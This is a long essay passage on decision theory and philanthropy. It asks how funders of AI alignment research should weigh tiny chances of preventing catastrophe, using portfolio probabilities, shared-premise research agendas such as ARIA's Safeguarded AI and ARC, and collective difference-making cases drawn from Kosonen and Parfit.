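The chance of at least one success depends heavily on what counts as success. The team in the earlier example had a 30% chance of building a working test for hidden goals in AI models, but only a 3 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe. If a funder made 100 independent grants like that, about 30 of the tests would work, and the chance that none worked would be negligible. The chance that the portfolio prevented a catastrophe would be about 3 in 10,000.

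Milestones and final reports record the first kind of success. AISI pays its grantees monthly in arrears, subject to reports on milestones, and each project ends with an evaluation of its findings and impact. A fund's grantees could meet nearly all their milestones without changing the chance of catastrophe. Coefficient Giving's examples of hits are also visible achievements, such as its support for the laboratory of David Baker, who later won a 2024 Nobel Prize for protein design. A grant that prevented a catastrophe might leave no such evidence, because the catastrophe would never have happened.

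The formula can also overstate the chance of averting a catastrophe. Kosonen assumed a total AI risk of 0.1%, so on those figures no amount of money can have a 1% chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. The last row of the table works for 100 million separate lotteries, but not for 100 million donations like Shivani's, because they all fail together in the 99.9% of cases where there is no catastrophe to prevent.

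A better calculation separates the two questions. Let *b* be the probability that a catastrophe is coming if the funder does nothing, and *q* the chance that any one grant would stop it if so. If the grants are independent once a catastrophe is on its way, the chance that the portfolio prevents it is

*b* × [1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ].

For Shivani, *b* is 1 in 1,000 and *q* is 1 in 10 million, which multiply to the same 1 in 10 billion as before. The first 10 million donations, costing $100 billion, would have a 0.063% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Spending the full $1 trillion would raise this to just under 0.1%, and spending more would hardly change it.

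The correction barely matters for small portfolios, but it does matter for the claim that a large enough portfolio is very likely to succeed. Each additional grant brings the portfolio's chance of making a difference closer to *b*. If *b* is 10%, even a perfect portfolio has a 90% chance of making no difference, because there would be nothing to prevent.

### How long the long run is

The long-run argument for maximizing expected value relies on the law of large numbers. If someone repeats a gamble enough times, with independent results, their average payoff will almost certainly be close to the expected value. Expected value is then a good guide to what they will actually get.

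The number of successes is fairly predictable only if the number of grants is large compared with 1/*p*, where *p* is each grant's chance of success. With *N* grants, the expected number of successes is *N* × *p*, and for small *p* the actual number typically differs from this by about the square root of the expected number. If a funder expects 100 successes, the actual number will usually be within about 10 of that. If it expects one, there is a 37% chance of none. To expect 100 successes, the funder needs 10,000 grants with a 1% chance each, or 100 million with a one-in-a-million chance each.

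The argument does work in some cases, such as a bet the economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague over lunch, with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, explains that this seems sensible because the series has an expected gain of $5,000 and less than a 0.5% chance of a loss.

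Suppose instead that each bet has a one-in-a-million chance of winning $150 million and otherwise loses $100. The expected gain per bet is still about $50, but after a hundred bets the colleague would have a 99.99% chance of being $10,000 poorer. Even after a million bets, he would have a 37% chance of having won nothing and lost $100 million. He would therefore no longer have his reason for accepting the series.

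Samuelson thought his colleague was being inconsistent even about the original bets. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet however rich or poor the earlier bets had made him. Then he would refuse the hundredth bet whatever had happened in the first 99, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100. For the same reason he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. This proof assumes he maximizes expected *utility*, a measure of how much he values each level of wealth. It may not apply to him if winning some money would make him more willing to gamble.

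A foundation faces a similar challenge if it would reject each grant considered separately but approve the whole programme. If its staff would turn down the hundredth grant whatever happened to the other 99, they need to explain why they would fund all hundred.

One could defend the colleague with a theory that allows more aversion to risk. Thoma discusses the philosopher Lara Buchak's proposal, in which a person starts from the worst possible outcome and adds the value of each improvement, weighted by some function of the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious person might square the chance. In Samuelson's bet, the worst outcome is −$100 and the chance of doing $300 better is 50%, so the bet is worth −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −$25. Two bets together are worth −$12.50, but three are worth about $9, and a hundred are worth more than $4,000.

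This fits the colleague's choices, but Thoma argues that it also undermines the theory. People face small gambles throughout their lives. If they judge their choices as parts of a long series, even a theory designed for cautious people will recommend roughly the same choices as expected value theory. A funder who makes many modest grants, each with a reasonable chance of success, therefore has little room to be cautious about any single one.

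Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that the law of large numbers describes what happens as the number of repetitions approaches infinity, but people make a limited number of choices. In one example, a donor can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101 people. If the donor values results by the square root of the number cured, the certain cure remains better until the choice comes up more than 2,540 times. If the donor uses a logarithmic scale, the gamble takes 5,060 repetitions to become better. Some cautious donors never switch, because their attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on what they have already won or lost.

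These numbers grow as success becomes less likely. A one-in-a-million chance of curing 1.01 million people has the same expected value, but the square-root donor would need to repeat it about 26 million times, which is more grants than any foundation makes.

Wilkinson proves that for many attitudes to risk, a person who makes a choice only once should still follow expected value if enough other risky choices will come after it. But however many choices follow, some possible gamble has stakes high enough to be an exception. Wilkinson gives McCormick's decision to fund research on the pill as an example of a rare, high-stakes choice. McCormick's grant is evidence that long shots can succeed, but if it had failed, she couldn't have relied on later choices to make up for the loss.

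### Pascal's Hell

Repeating a gamble with a high expected value can make it harder to justify, as in a case Kosonen describes. Satan offers to flip a heavily biased coin for Pascal. On heads, he will create an enormous number of happy planets. On tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, after which he will return and make the same offer again. The Sun will end life on Earth in a billion years, so he can make about 20 million offers.

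The chance that heads ever comes up is one in a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by a googol (10¹⁰⁰) zeros. But Satan can make the prize as large as he likes, so accepting every offer has a far higher expected value than refusing. Pascal accepts, so humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years.

Anyone who defends expected value on the grounds that it almost always works best in the long run should tell Pascal to refuse, because his 20 million repetitions are tiny compared with 1/*p*, even though they outnumber the grants any foundation will ever make. In Kosonen's story, Satan then makes the same offer on other planets, whose inhabitants also accept. More gamblers don't help either, because they almost certainly all lose.

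*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) considers the long run across everyone's decisions. Wilkinson accepts Monton's point about living only once as a reasonable concern for someone planning their own life, but points out that countless people's decisions determine how well the world goes. If they all maximize expected value, even fanatical choices will turn out well overall, given enough of them. Wilkinson adds in a note that the universe plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers, which would be enough to overcome even Satan's odds if their gambles were independent.

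A further difficulty for alignment funding is that humanity has only one future to lose, whereas Samuelson's colleague can win $200 many times and a health charity can save one village after another. Two grants that would each prevent the same extinction do no more good than one. Even if several separate catastrophes are possible and a funder tries to prevent them all, the results can't average out as they would over thousands of worlds. The long-run argument is therefore a good reason for a funder to accept many technical failures, but a much weaker reason to accept a tiny chance of preventing extinction.

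### A threshold for each funder

A funder who ignores small probabilities only needs enough grants to raise the portfolio's chance of making a difference above the threshold, not enough to make success likely. The portfolio of 1,000 one-in-a-million grants will almost certainly fail, but its 0.1% chance of a success is ten times Buffon's threshold.

At Kosonen's rate, a $100 million programme lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in a million. The table applies this rate to several funders' budgets, with the figures for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic Ventures taken from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The rate is rough and out of date, and not all the money will go to alignment, so the table shows how a threshold would sort the budgets but is weak evidence of what the funders will achieve.

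| Funder or grant | Amount | Reduction in risk at Kosonen's rate | Reaches one in a million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, since 2017 | Just under $35 million | About 1 in 3 million | No |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million (about $35 million) | About 1 in 3 million | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, planned giving | $20–40 million | 1 in 5 million to 1 in 2.5 million | No |
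| Macroscopic Ventures, planned giving for one year | $100 million | 1 in a million | Just |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $160 million | About 1 in 600,000 | Yes |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety in 2025 | $351 million | About 1 in 300,000 | Yes |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety in 2026 | Over $1 billion | More than 1 in 100,000 | Yes |

If probabilities below one in a million are ignored, a single grant to Resolution still counts, but more than 820 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund count for nothing, even taken together. This is awkward if large grants depend on small ones. EA Funds argues that they do, because organizations need small early grants before they can become established and receive large ones. It says a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens.

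Splitting a budget among donors can change whether its chance of making a difference is ignored, even when the grants stay the same. Suppose one foundation spends $100 million on 10,000 grants of $10,000 each, and together the grants have a one in a million chance of averting a catastrophe, which just meets the threshold for consideration. If 10,000 separate donors fund one of these grants each, the world has the same chance of avoiding the catastrophe. But each donor has only a 1 in 10 billion chance of making a difference, so each ignores it.

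When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, its managers decided to split the remaining money, with about $2.8 million going to existing applications and other longtermist projects and about $0.9 million to the new fund. At Kosonen's rate, the whole balance has about a 1 in 27 million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and the two parts have chances of about 1 in 36 million and 1 in 110 million. Someone who ignores probabilities below 1 in 30 million would have approved of spending the balance before the split, but would see no value in spending either part afterwards.

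It isn't always clear what counts as one funder. Much of the larger share will go through Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders choose whose evaluations to follow. When more than one wants to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The first round should distribute $15–25 million, which could be counted as a single budget, several budgets, or a small part of what the wealthiest participants give each year.

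### Whether a bigger budget can make a grant better

The size of a funder's budget can affect what a grant achieves. EA Funds argues that a fund hears about more projects than an individual donor, has more experience in judging them, and spends less on administration per grant. *Regranting in 2026* argues instead for dividing money among many part-time grantmakers. It argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000, partly because they know researchers the professional has never met. Both arguments concern which projects get money and how well they use it.

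If a threshold applies to each funder's whole budget, two funders can reach different verdicts on the same grant. Suppose two foundations are each considering giving $10,000 to the same researcher, with the same 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. One has already committed $100 million to other alignment projects, and the other has committed nothing. Only the first has reason to make the grant, even though its other grants don't help the researcher and may have ended years ago.

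Beckstead and Thomas raise a similar objection to timid theories in general. On such theories, the best choice can depend on events far away in space and time that the choice can't affect. The first foundation's old grants are less distant, but they are just as irrelevant to what the new one will accomplish.

The best defence of the per-funder threshold is that a funder controls its own budget, as a driver controls her own trips, whereas 10,000 strangers may have no way to act together. This defence would be stronger if foundations made a single decision about each year's spending. But Coefficient Giving has been moving decisions closer to individual grantmakers, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. If the threshold applies to whatever one decision-maker controls, giving staff more freedom could split a budget that meets the threshold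 into smaller ones that fall below it.

Control also doesn't fully explain why small probabilities of harm should be added together. Suppose a company plans experiments that together have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and its regulator ignores any probability smaller than that. The company could divide the experiments among 10,000 independent subsidiaries, each with a 1 in 10 billion chance of causing the catastrophe. A regulator who judged each subsidiary separately would have to approve them all, even though the total risk to the public would be the same.

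## One research agenda whose grants share an assumption

The number of grants in a portfolio matters much less if they all depend on the same assumption. Kosonen gives an extreme example, in which a googolplex of people each pay Pascal's mugger. If Pascal is right that the chance of the mugger having magical powers is 1 in 10 quadrillion, then the chance that anyone gets the happy days he promised is also 1 in 10 quadrillion, however many people pay. If each person met a different mugger instead, and the muggers' powers were independent, at least one promise would almost certainly come true.

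Someone who maximizes expected value has no reason to treat these two crowds differently, because the expected number of happy days is the same for both. But someone who adds up everyone's chances and then ignores small totals would tell the second crowd to pay and the first not to.

### A ceiling on the chance of success

Let *q* now stand for the probability that an agenda's central assumption, or premise, is true. Suppose that no grant can succeed if the premise is false. If it is true, each of *N* grants succeeds independently with probability *s*. The chance of at least one success is

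*q* × [1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ].

This has the same form as the previous section's formula for preventing a catastrophe, with *q* instead of the baseline risk as the ceiling. The table uses invented figures of 1% for *q* and 10% for *s*, which give each grant a 0.1% chance of success.

| Number of grants | Chance of any success, shared premise | Chance of any success, fully independent grants |
|---|---|---|
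| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.65% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.99% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 63% |

The expected number of successes is the same in both columns, at 0.05 for 50 grants. If the grants share a premise, there is a 1% chance of about five successes, whereas if they are independent, there is a 4.9% chance of at least one, and usually only one. This difference may not matter to a funder who wants as many successes as possible, but it should matter to one trying to prevent a single catastrophe, because one success may be enough and the other four would add little.

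Because of the ceiling, adding more grants cannot lift a portfolio above a threshold if the premise they share is below it. Suppose a funder ignores chances below one in a million and considers 10,000 grants that all rely on a premise with a 1 in 100 million chance of being true. If *s* is again 10%, each grant has a 1 in a billion chance of success. Treating the grants as independent would put the chance that at least one succeeds at about 1 in 100,000, well above the threshold. Since every grant fails if the premise is false, the true chance cannot exceed 1 in 100 million, which is well below the threshold.

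A shared premise also makes early results more informative. In the table's example, ten failures in a row lower the probability that the premise is true from 1% to 0.35%, and 50 failures lower it to about 1 in 19,000. One success proves the premise and raises each remaining grant's chance of success from 0.1% to 10%. The first ten grants have about two-thirds as much chance of producing at least one success as all 50 do, at a fifth of the cost, so a funder who can wait does better to fund a few first and see the results before funding more.

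### Twenty-two projects and one framework

*Safeguarded AI* is a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency. David Dalrymple (2024) set out the original plan in a document of the same name. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI agent act only within agreed limits. People and AI systems would together build a mathematical model of, for example, a power grid, and write down what counts as harm. The AI would then have to prove that the probability of harm stays below a set limit.

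Dalrymple wanted to refute three objections: that nobody can specify real-world safety mathematically, that AI systems meeting such a specification could not compete with ordinary ones, and that nobody would use them. He thought refuting any one would be worthwhile, but that a viable path to safe transformative AI required refuting all three. If each refutation had a 50% chance of success (an invented figure), given success on the previous ones, the chance of refuting all three would be 12.5%.

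ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 projects in the programme's theory strand, with teams in places from Edinburgh to Pisa and Tallinn, but ARIA intends them to produce a single document. It is a dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems will write models, specifications and proofs. The rest of the programme was supposed to build on that document.

*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 plan by Nora Ammann, describes the technical bet behind this work: that category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures relate and combine, can provide one framework for systems as different as circuits and software. If the framework proves too cumbersome to use, the teams' joint product fails, however good each contribution is. Some projects could still be useful separately. For example, one team is working on certificates that prove facts about systems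 with random behaviour, which other researchers could use without adopting the framework.

A later version of ARIA's *Funded projects* marks at least seven of the 22 projects as closed, though that may only mean they finished on schedule.

### When a premise fails

Some of the programme's assumptions have already proved wrong. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had cancelled an £18 million award for machine learning research because he had come to think it would probably find no team worth funding. He expected ordinary frontier models to soon have many of the capabilities the team was meant to develop. ARIA moved the money to the mathematical tools.

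ARIA also dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems such as power grids. It said AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available.

The original plan also needed international cooperation. Dalrymple hoped governments would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with safety guarantees. To agree, they would need to believe that this approach could make the world safe within 15 years and provide at least 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. Ammann now thinks timely international consensus on the gatekeeper is less likely, and has shifted the programme's focus to making society more resilient. According to the show notes for the 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple no longer expects the world to coordinate to make everyone use AI safely. He now hopes that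 well-behaved AI systems will use the tools to prove things to one another and unite against rogue ones.

No theory project could have made up for the loss of that cooperation, and adding 22 more wouldn't have helped. The work continues with a new purpose. On its current funding page for *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA invites applications from teams that will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Under Ammann's plan, the programme will end in late 2027.

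The formula doesn't account for this kind of change, because it assumes a grant is worthless if its premise is false. Suppose that each of the 50 grants in the first example also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in some unrelated way if the premise is false. The total then rises from 0.99% to about 1.5%, which is above the supposed ceiling. A funder who judges an agenda only by its original premise can therefore underestimate it.

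But a new purpose can bring new shared assumptions. Ammann's plan relies on AI agents to do much of the proving, without anyone having to trust them blindly. How much they can help depends on their reliability, and Ammann leaves open whether the programme should assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

### An agenda with published odds

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, has a narrower agenda. It wants to explain mechanistically why a neural network behaves as it does, predict from the explanation how the network will behave in new situations, and use the predictions to train it better. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned as its executive director in 2026, writes that the plan rests mainly on two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks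 is very likely. The second is that finding such an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place, which he thinks is less than 50% likely.

The plan works only if both bets succeed, so hiring more researchers can't raise its chance of success above 50%. Christiano estimates about a 10% chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Including smaller benefits, he expects the next few years of work to cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

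That is an absolute reduction of 1 in 250, or 40 times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. If 100 equal grants (an invented number) paid for the work, each grant's average share would be 1 in 25,000. Someone with Buffon's threshold would fund the agenda as a whole but reject each grant judged on its own. The agenda is not a Pascalian long shot on Christiano's figures, although a sceptic might give much lower ones.

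Christiano argues that if every safety project with similar resources were equally promising, some of them would succeed. How likely this is depends on whether the projects share an assumption. Twenty independent projects, each with a 10% chance of success, have an 88% chance of at least one success. Suppose instead that they all need the same premise to be true, and that the premise has a 50% chance of being true. If each project has an independent 20% chance of success when the premise is true, it still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 49%.

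ARC's premises have also changed. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that explaining anything interesting about a network requires solving "capacity allocation" (roughly, deciding how to divide a limited computing budget among the things that need explaining). If this is essential but impossible, every part of the agenda fails. According to a later reply to the critique, ARC's plan has become much more concrete and no longer seems to need capacity allocation. In an overview of its research, ARC notes that much of what it now considers central is missing from both the critique and its own earlier summary. A funder who rejected the agenda because of capacity allocation would need to reassess it, even though its name and general aim are the same.

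### Where one agenda ends

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Dalrymple wrote with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, describes a family of approaches that includes Safeguarded AI. These approaches all use a model of the world, a formal specification of safety and a verifier. The paper gives seven central examples, by different researchers. A funder could treat the whole family as one agenda, each approach as a separate agenda, or the 22 theory projects as an agenda.

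The projects in each of these groupings have something in common, but a funder has to pick one grouping to apply a threshold. Suppose the funder can choose how to spread 50 grants, each with the same 0.1% chance of success as before.

| How the funder spreads the 50 grants | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| All in one agenda | 0.99% |
| Ten in each of five agendas that share a broader premise | 2.9% |
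| Ten in each of five unrelated agendas | 3.2% |
| One in each of 50 unrelated agendas | 4.9% |

In the second row, the broader premise has a 10% chance of being true, and if it is, each agenda's own premise independently has a 10% chance. The five agendas therefore do almost as well as five unrelated ones. If the broader premise had only a 1% chance but guaranteed the agendas' own premises, the funder would be back at 0.99%. The funder can therefore conclude little from the agendas' shared premise until it knows how likely that premise is to be false.

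Spreading money across agendas therefore avoids the ceiling, but only if other agendas are worth funding. They can be less promising than the first. After 50 grants to the agenda in the first row, a 51st adds only about 1 in 190,000 to the chance of success, because it matters only if the premise is true and all the earlier grants have failed. The first grant to an unrelated agenda whose premise is a tenth as likely to be true adds about 1 in 10,000, or 19 times as much.

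A threshold applied to whole agendas can lead to the opposite choice. Suppose the funder ignores any agenda with less than a 1 in 200 chance of success. The first agenda passes because its chance is 0.99%, but the new one fails because its chance can never exceed 0.1%. The funder therefore makes the 51st grant to the first agenda and rejects the better grant to the new one. A threshold of 1 in 200 is unrealistically high, but a threshold of one in a million gives the same result if both premises are 5,000 times less likely.

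The funder could avoid the mistake by classifying both agendas as one. An applicant could likewise describe a doubtful project as part of a popular programme. The funder might try to prevent this by grouping grants by how strongly their successes are correlated instead of by name. That is a better test, but correlation comes in degrees, so the funder would need a second threshold for how much correlation puts two grants in the same agenda.

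### Assumptions that every agenda shares

Even agendas with little technical overlap may fail together. Christiano sorts most current alignment research into three groups, which aim to shape what models learn, prevent them from doing harm, and detect misalignment. He thinks the methods within each of the first two groups are very correlated with one another. Detecting misalignment may not provide a way to fix it. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

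This is his main argument for funding ARC, whose approach might still work if the others fail. Such a backup can be worth more than a project with a higher chance of success if that project would succeed only when existing methods work anyway.

ARC still needs enough time to do its work. Christiano expects that even successful efforts to delay dangerous AI would probably postpone it by months or years, not decades. An alignment method also helps only if developers use it, which is why Dalrymple's plan included showing that organizations would adopt the gatekeeper. In a comment on his essay, Christiano adds that existing methods might be good enough in principle, but an AI takeover might still happen because developers implement them badly.

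If every agenda can succeed only if there is enough time and developers use its solution, then they all count as one agenda under the broadest grouping. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 50% chance of enough time and, given that, a 40% chance that developers would use a solution. Then no collection of research grants can have more than a 20% chance of producing a solution that developers use in time.

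People can partly control these conditions, unlike the mugger's powers. A grant that raised the chance of adoption from 40% to 41% would raise the ceiling for every agenda from 20% to 20.5%. The grant would produce no alignment research itself, and its value would depend on other people's projects succeeding. A funder who judges one agenda at a time would have to divide the benefit among all the agendas, and might then find each share too small to count.

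## Many funders who each have a negligible chance of success

Spreading a benefit over many funders can make it seem to disappear, just as spreading it over many agendas can. Kosonen illustrates this with an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting the asteroid. If enough of them are used, at least one will probably succeed, but using each one has a small downside.

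Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 million people each operate one system. Each system has an independent 1 in 2 million chance of stopping the asteroid, and every operator ignores probabilities below one in a million. An operator who uses state discounting ignores the state in which her launch makes the difference. In the remaining states, launching only costs her money, so she doesn't launch. The others reason the same way and the asteroid hits, although they would have had a 99.3% chance of stopping it if they had all launched.

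An operator who expects the others to launch has even less reason to join them. Her chance of making a difference is 1 in 2 million if nobody else launches and about 1 in 300 million if everybody else does, because then her missile matters only if all the others miss. She ignores both chances, but someone who maximizes expected value would launch either way, as long as she gave up little by doing so. With 8 billion lives at stake, her launch saves 4,000 lives in expectation if she acts alone and about 27 if everyone else launches too.

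Kosonen also has a version for people who ignore improbable outcomes instead of improbable states. Many asteroids approach the Earth, and each system can target only one. If 5 million asteroids each have a 1 in 2 million chance of hitting, there is a 92% chance that at least one will, yet each operator ignores the asteroid she could stop. This version works only if operators treat each asteroid's impact as a separate outcome, since none of them could ignore a 92% chance that something will hit the Earth.

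### Voters and nuclear engineers

The philosopher Derek Parfit called these *each-we dilemmas*. A theory faces one if, in some cases, "if each does better in this theory's terms, we do worse". In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, two selfish people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Kosonen points out that an each-we dilemma can arise among people who are impartial, altruistic and agreed on the same moral theory. The operators all want to save the Earth, and a single discounter in charge of all 10 million systems would launch them.

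Parfit himself thought people should not ignore small chances when a great deal is at stake. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, a letter to *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, replied to two essays that advised act utilitarians to ignore small chances in such cases. He objected that act utilitarians, who try to do whatever has the greatest expected benefit for everyone, would have no reason to vote or to contribute to countless other public goods if they followed this advice.

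His example was a US presidential election in which one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the result. There were about 200 million Americans at the time, so the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is

(average benefit per American × 200 million) / 100 million,

or twice the average benefit per person. If voting costs someone an hour that she values at $20 (an invented figure), it is worth doing as long as the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than $10. A voter who ignores chances below one in a million can't use this argument.

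Parfit also wrote that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of accidentally killing one person, but that most people think a nuclear engineer should consider the same chance of killing a million. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) repeats both examples and adds a calculation. Suppose each component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. If there were 100 reactors with 1,000 such components each (again invented numbers), engineers who ignored those chances could expect a catastrophe every ten days.

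The book therefore gives two separate reasons to count a small chance: the stakes are very high, or people will take the chance many times. Opponents of fanaticism reject the first reason, since a mugger can always raise the stakes. But they can accept the second, which doesn't depend on the size of the payoff. Repetition alone is enough to show what went wrong in Asteroid, where 10 million people each had the same small chance.

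Ignoring one person's contribution may also seem reasonable partly because people misjudge its size. *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems* (2024) reports that people often think collective action is worthwhile when individual action is not, even if the expected ratio of costs to benefits is the same. It attributes this "collective action bias" to the difficulty of appreciating an effect that is much smaller than the problem. The feeling that one donor can't make a difference is therefore weaker evidence for discounting, though this doesn't prove that discounting is wrong.

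### Two versions of collective difference-making

Kosonen argues that discounters can avoid each-we dilemmas only by taking other people's choices into account and asking whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. Kosonen calls this *collective difference-making* and describes two versions.

One option is to choose a threshold low enough to prevent the dilemma, and to lower it again if another dilemma arises. In Asteroid, the threshold would have to be below 1 in 2 million for an operator who expects to act alone, and below 1 in 300 million for one who expects everyone else to launch. If there were ten times as many systems, each a tenth as accurate, the group's chance of success would be about the same, but the threshold would have to be ten times lower. We can repeat this step indefinitely, so no fixed threshold prevents the dilemma in every possible case. A lower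 threshold also affects unrelated decisions. An operator who lowers hers to 1 in 300 million because of the asteroid must then take seriously a lone inventor with a 1 in 100 million chance of success.

The other version keeps the threshold but judges everyone's choices together, much as Monton and Smith would judge one driver's trips. If the total probability of an outcome is above the threshold, nobody ignores their own chance of contributing to it. The operators' combined chance is 99.3%, so each takes her own 1 in 2 million chance into account and launches. Shivani considers what she and other donors can do together. Kosonen estimates that $1 billion of spending on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. With a threshold of one in a million, she should therefore not ignore her donation. This works only if the chances are reasonably independent, since a crowd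 that pays one mugger is no more likely to succeed than a single victim.

### Why one person should count what others could do

Judging everyone together gives the right result in Asteroid, but we need a reason why the combined chance of 10 million missiles should matter to an operator who controls only one.

One answer comes from the philosopher Alexander Dietz, whom Kosonen cites. Dietz argued in 2016 that people can have a reason *as a group* to do something because together they would make things better. On this view, a group can have things it ought to do even if its members have never coordinated and never will. If the group's reason also gives each member a reason to do their part, each operator should launch. Parfit defends a similar idea with the case of two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Neither makes a difference, given what the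 other does, but both act wrongly because they kill him together.

This fits Asteroid less well than it first seems. For Parfit, the group that benefits people is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the benefit by all acting differently. If all 10 million operators launch, they can expect about five hits, and the group that saves the Earth then includes only the operators who hit. An operator could still launch in the hope of being one of them, but she ignores that chance because it is only 1 in 2 million.

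Parfit's principles can also permit everyone to do nothing. One of them requires people to join a beneficial group effort only if they believe that enough others will take part, and an operator who knows that the others are discounters does not believe this. A more useful principle here is that someone who could have persuaded the group to do better ought to have done so. The operators could sign an agreement that takes effect only if everybody signs. Once all the others have signed, the last signature raises the chance of survival by 99 percentage points, which no discounter would ignore. The operators must then keep their promises, even though each launch is as unlikely to matter as before. Parfit thought unanimity was hard to achieve in large groups, but a few foundations might achieve it more easily than 10 million strangers.

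The philosopher Julia Nefsky offers a different justification, which Kosonen also discusses. Nefsky argued in 2017 that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens. When the person acts, it must be undecided whether the outcome will happen and whether enough people will act, and the number who act must be part of what could decide the outcome. On this account, the main reason to vote is that the vote could help elect the better candidate, not its minuscule chance of deciding the result.

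It is unclear whether Nefsky would apply this to Asteroid. Nefsky had written earlier that a case would not seem to be one of collective harm if each person has a tiny chance of triggering the result, whatever the others do. This distinction also matters for alignment grants. A hundred grants that each pay for part of one large test are like votes, because every part counts towards the total. Grants for a hundred unrelated long shots are more like missiles, because a grant whose project fails may contribute nothing to the one that succeeds.

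Rule consequentialism avoids this difficulty. It requires people to follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. A rule telling the operators to launch would almost certainly save the Earth, so presumably each of them should follow it. But if rules decide when people may ignore small chances, a rule consequentialist must also consider the rule of never ignoring them. Apart from the cost of each launch, that rule does as well in Asteroid, and it requires no threshold or count of the other operators.

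The last justification comes from evidential decision theory, which recommends the act with the best expected outcome given that one performs it. Its rival, causal decision theory, counts only what the act causes. If the operators think alike, one who decides to launch has evidence that others will too, even though she does not influence them. In Asteroid, this evidence need not be strong. If launching makes her expect two more launches, the chance of stopping the asteroid rises by 1.5 in a million, which is above her threshold. Shivani would need much stronger evidence. Her donation lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion, so it would have to be evidence of about 10,000 donations like hers for the total reduction to reach one in a million.

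Kosonen acknowledges that evidential decision theory gives a discounter no reason to launch if the others are too different. Kosonen also reports an argument by MacAskill and colleagues that altruists who are unsure which theory is right should generally follow the evidential one, even if they think the causal one is more likely, because much more is at stake according to the evidential theory if there are many similar decision-makers. This argument helps Shivani only if enough donors reason as she does.

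### Who belongs to the group

To add up everyone's chances, we have to decide whom to include. Kosonen asks whether small children, animals, intelligent aliens and AI systems count. Under evidential decision theory, others count in proportion to how similar they are to the person deciding. We could instead count only those working towards a common goal, which would exclude aliens who don't know about Earth.

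A person who knows whom to count must still find out what choices they face, which seems impossible. Kosonen notes that this kind of ignorance is a problem for many theories, but that it may be worse for collective difference-making because whether an agent should ignore a possibility can depend on whether she already ignores it. Suppose she thinks there is a tiny probability that countless others face choices like hers. If she ignores that possibility, the group is small and she was right to ignore it, but if she counts it, the group is enormous and she was right to count it, so the rule gives her no way to choose.

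Kosonen leaves other details open. The rule might require only that many people face small chances, or it might also require that enough of them will act on those chances. It might add up only similar choices, such as attempts to stop the same asteroid, or include unrelated ones too. People may also disagree about the probabilities. If one funder gives an agenda a 1 in 1,000 chance and another gives it 1 in a billion, they need some way to decide which figure to use in the total.

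### Other planets and ancient Egypt

Collective difference-making also conflicts with *separability*, the principle that the ranking of two options should not depend on distant matters that neither affects. Kosonen shows this with a second case, Asteroid 2, in which many planets each face their own asteroid. Each planet has one defence system, which has a tiny chance of saving that planet and no effect on any other. With 10 million planets and the same 1 in 2 million chance as before, the operators can expect to save about five planets if they all launch.

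If each operator considers only her own planet, she stays idle and no planet survives. If she counts all the planets, she launches, but her decision depends on what is happening in places her missile cannot reach. If an astronomer discovered that the other planets did not exist, the operator would have a reason to let the asteroid hit hers. Kosonen describes this as a trade-off. A discounter who leaves out more agents will face more each-we dilemmas with them, including with future generations. Including more agents makes her choices depend more on remote events, and with enough agents she may hardly ever ignore a small chance.

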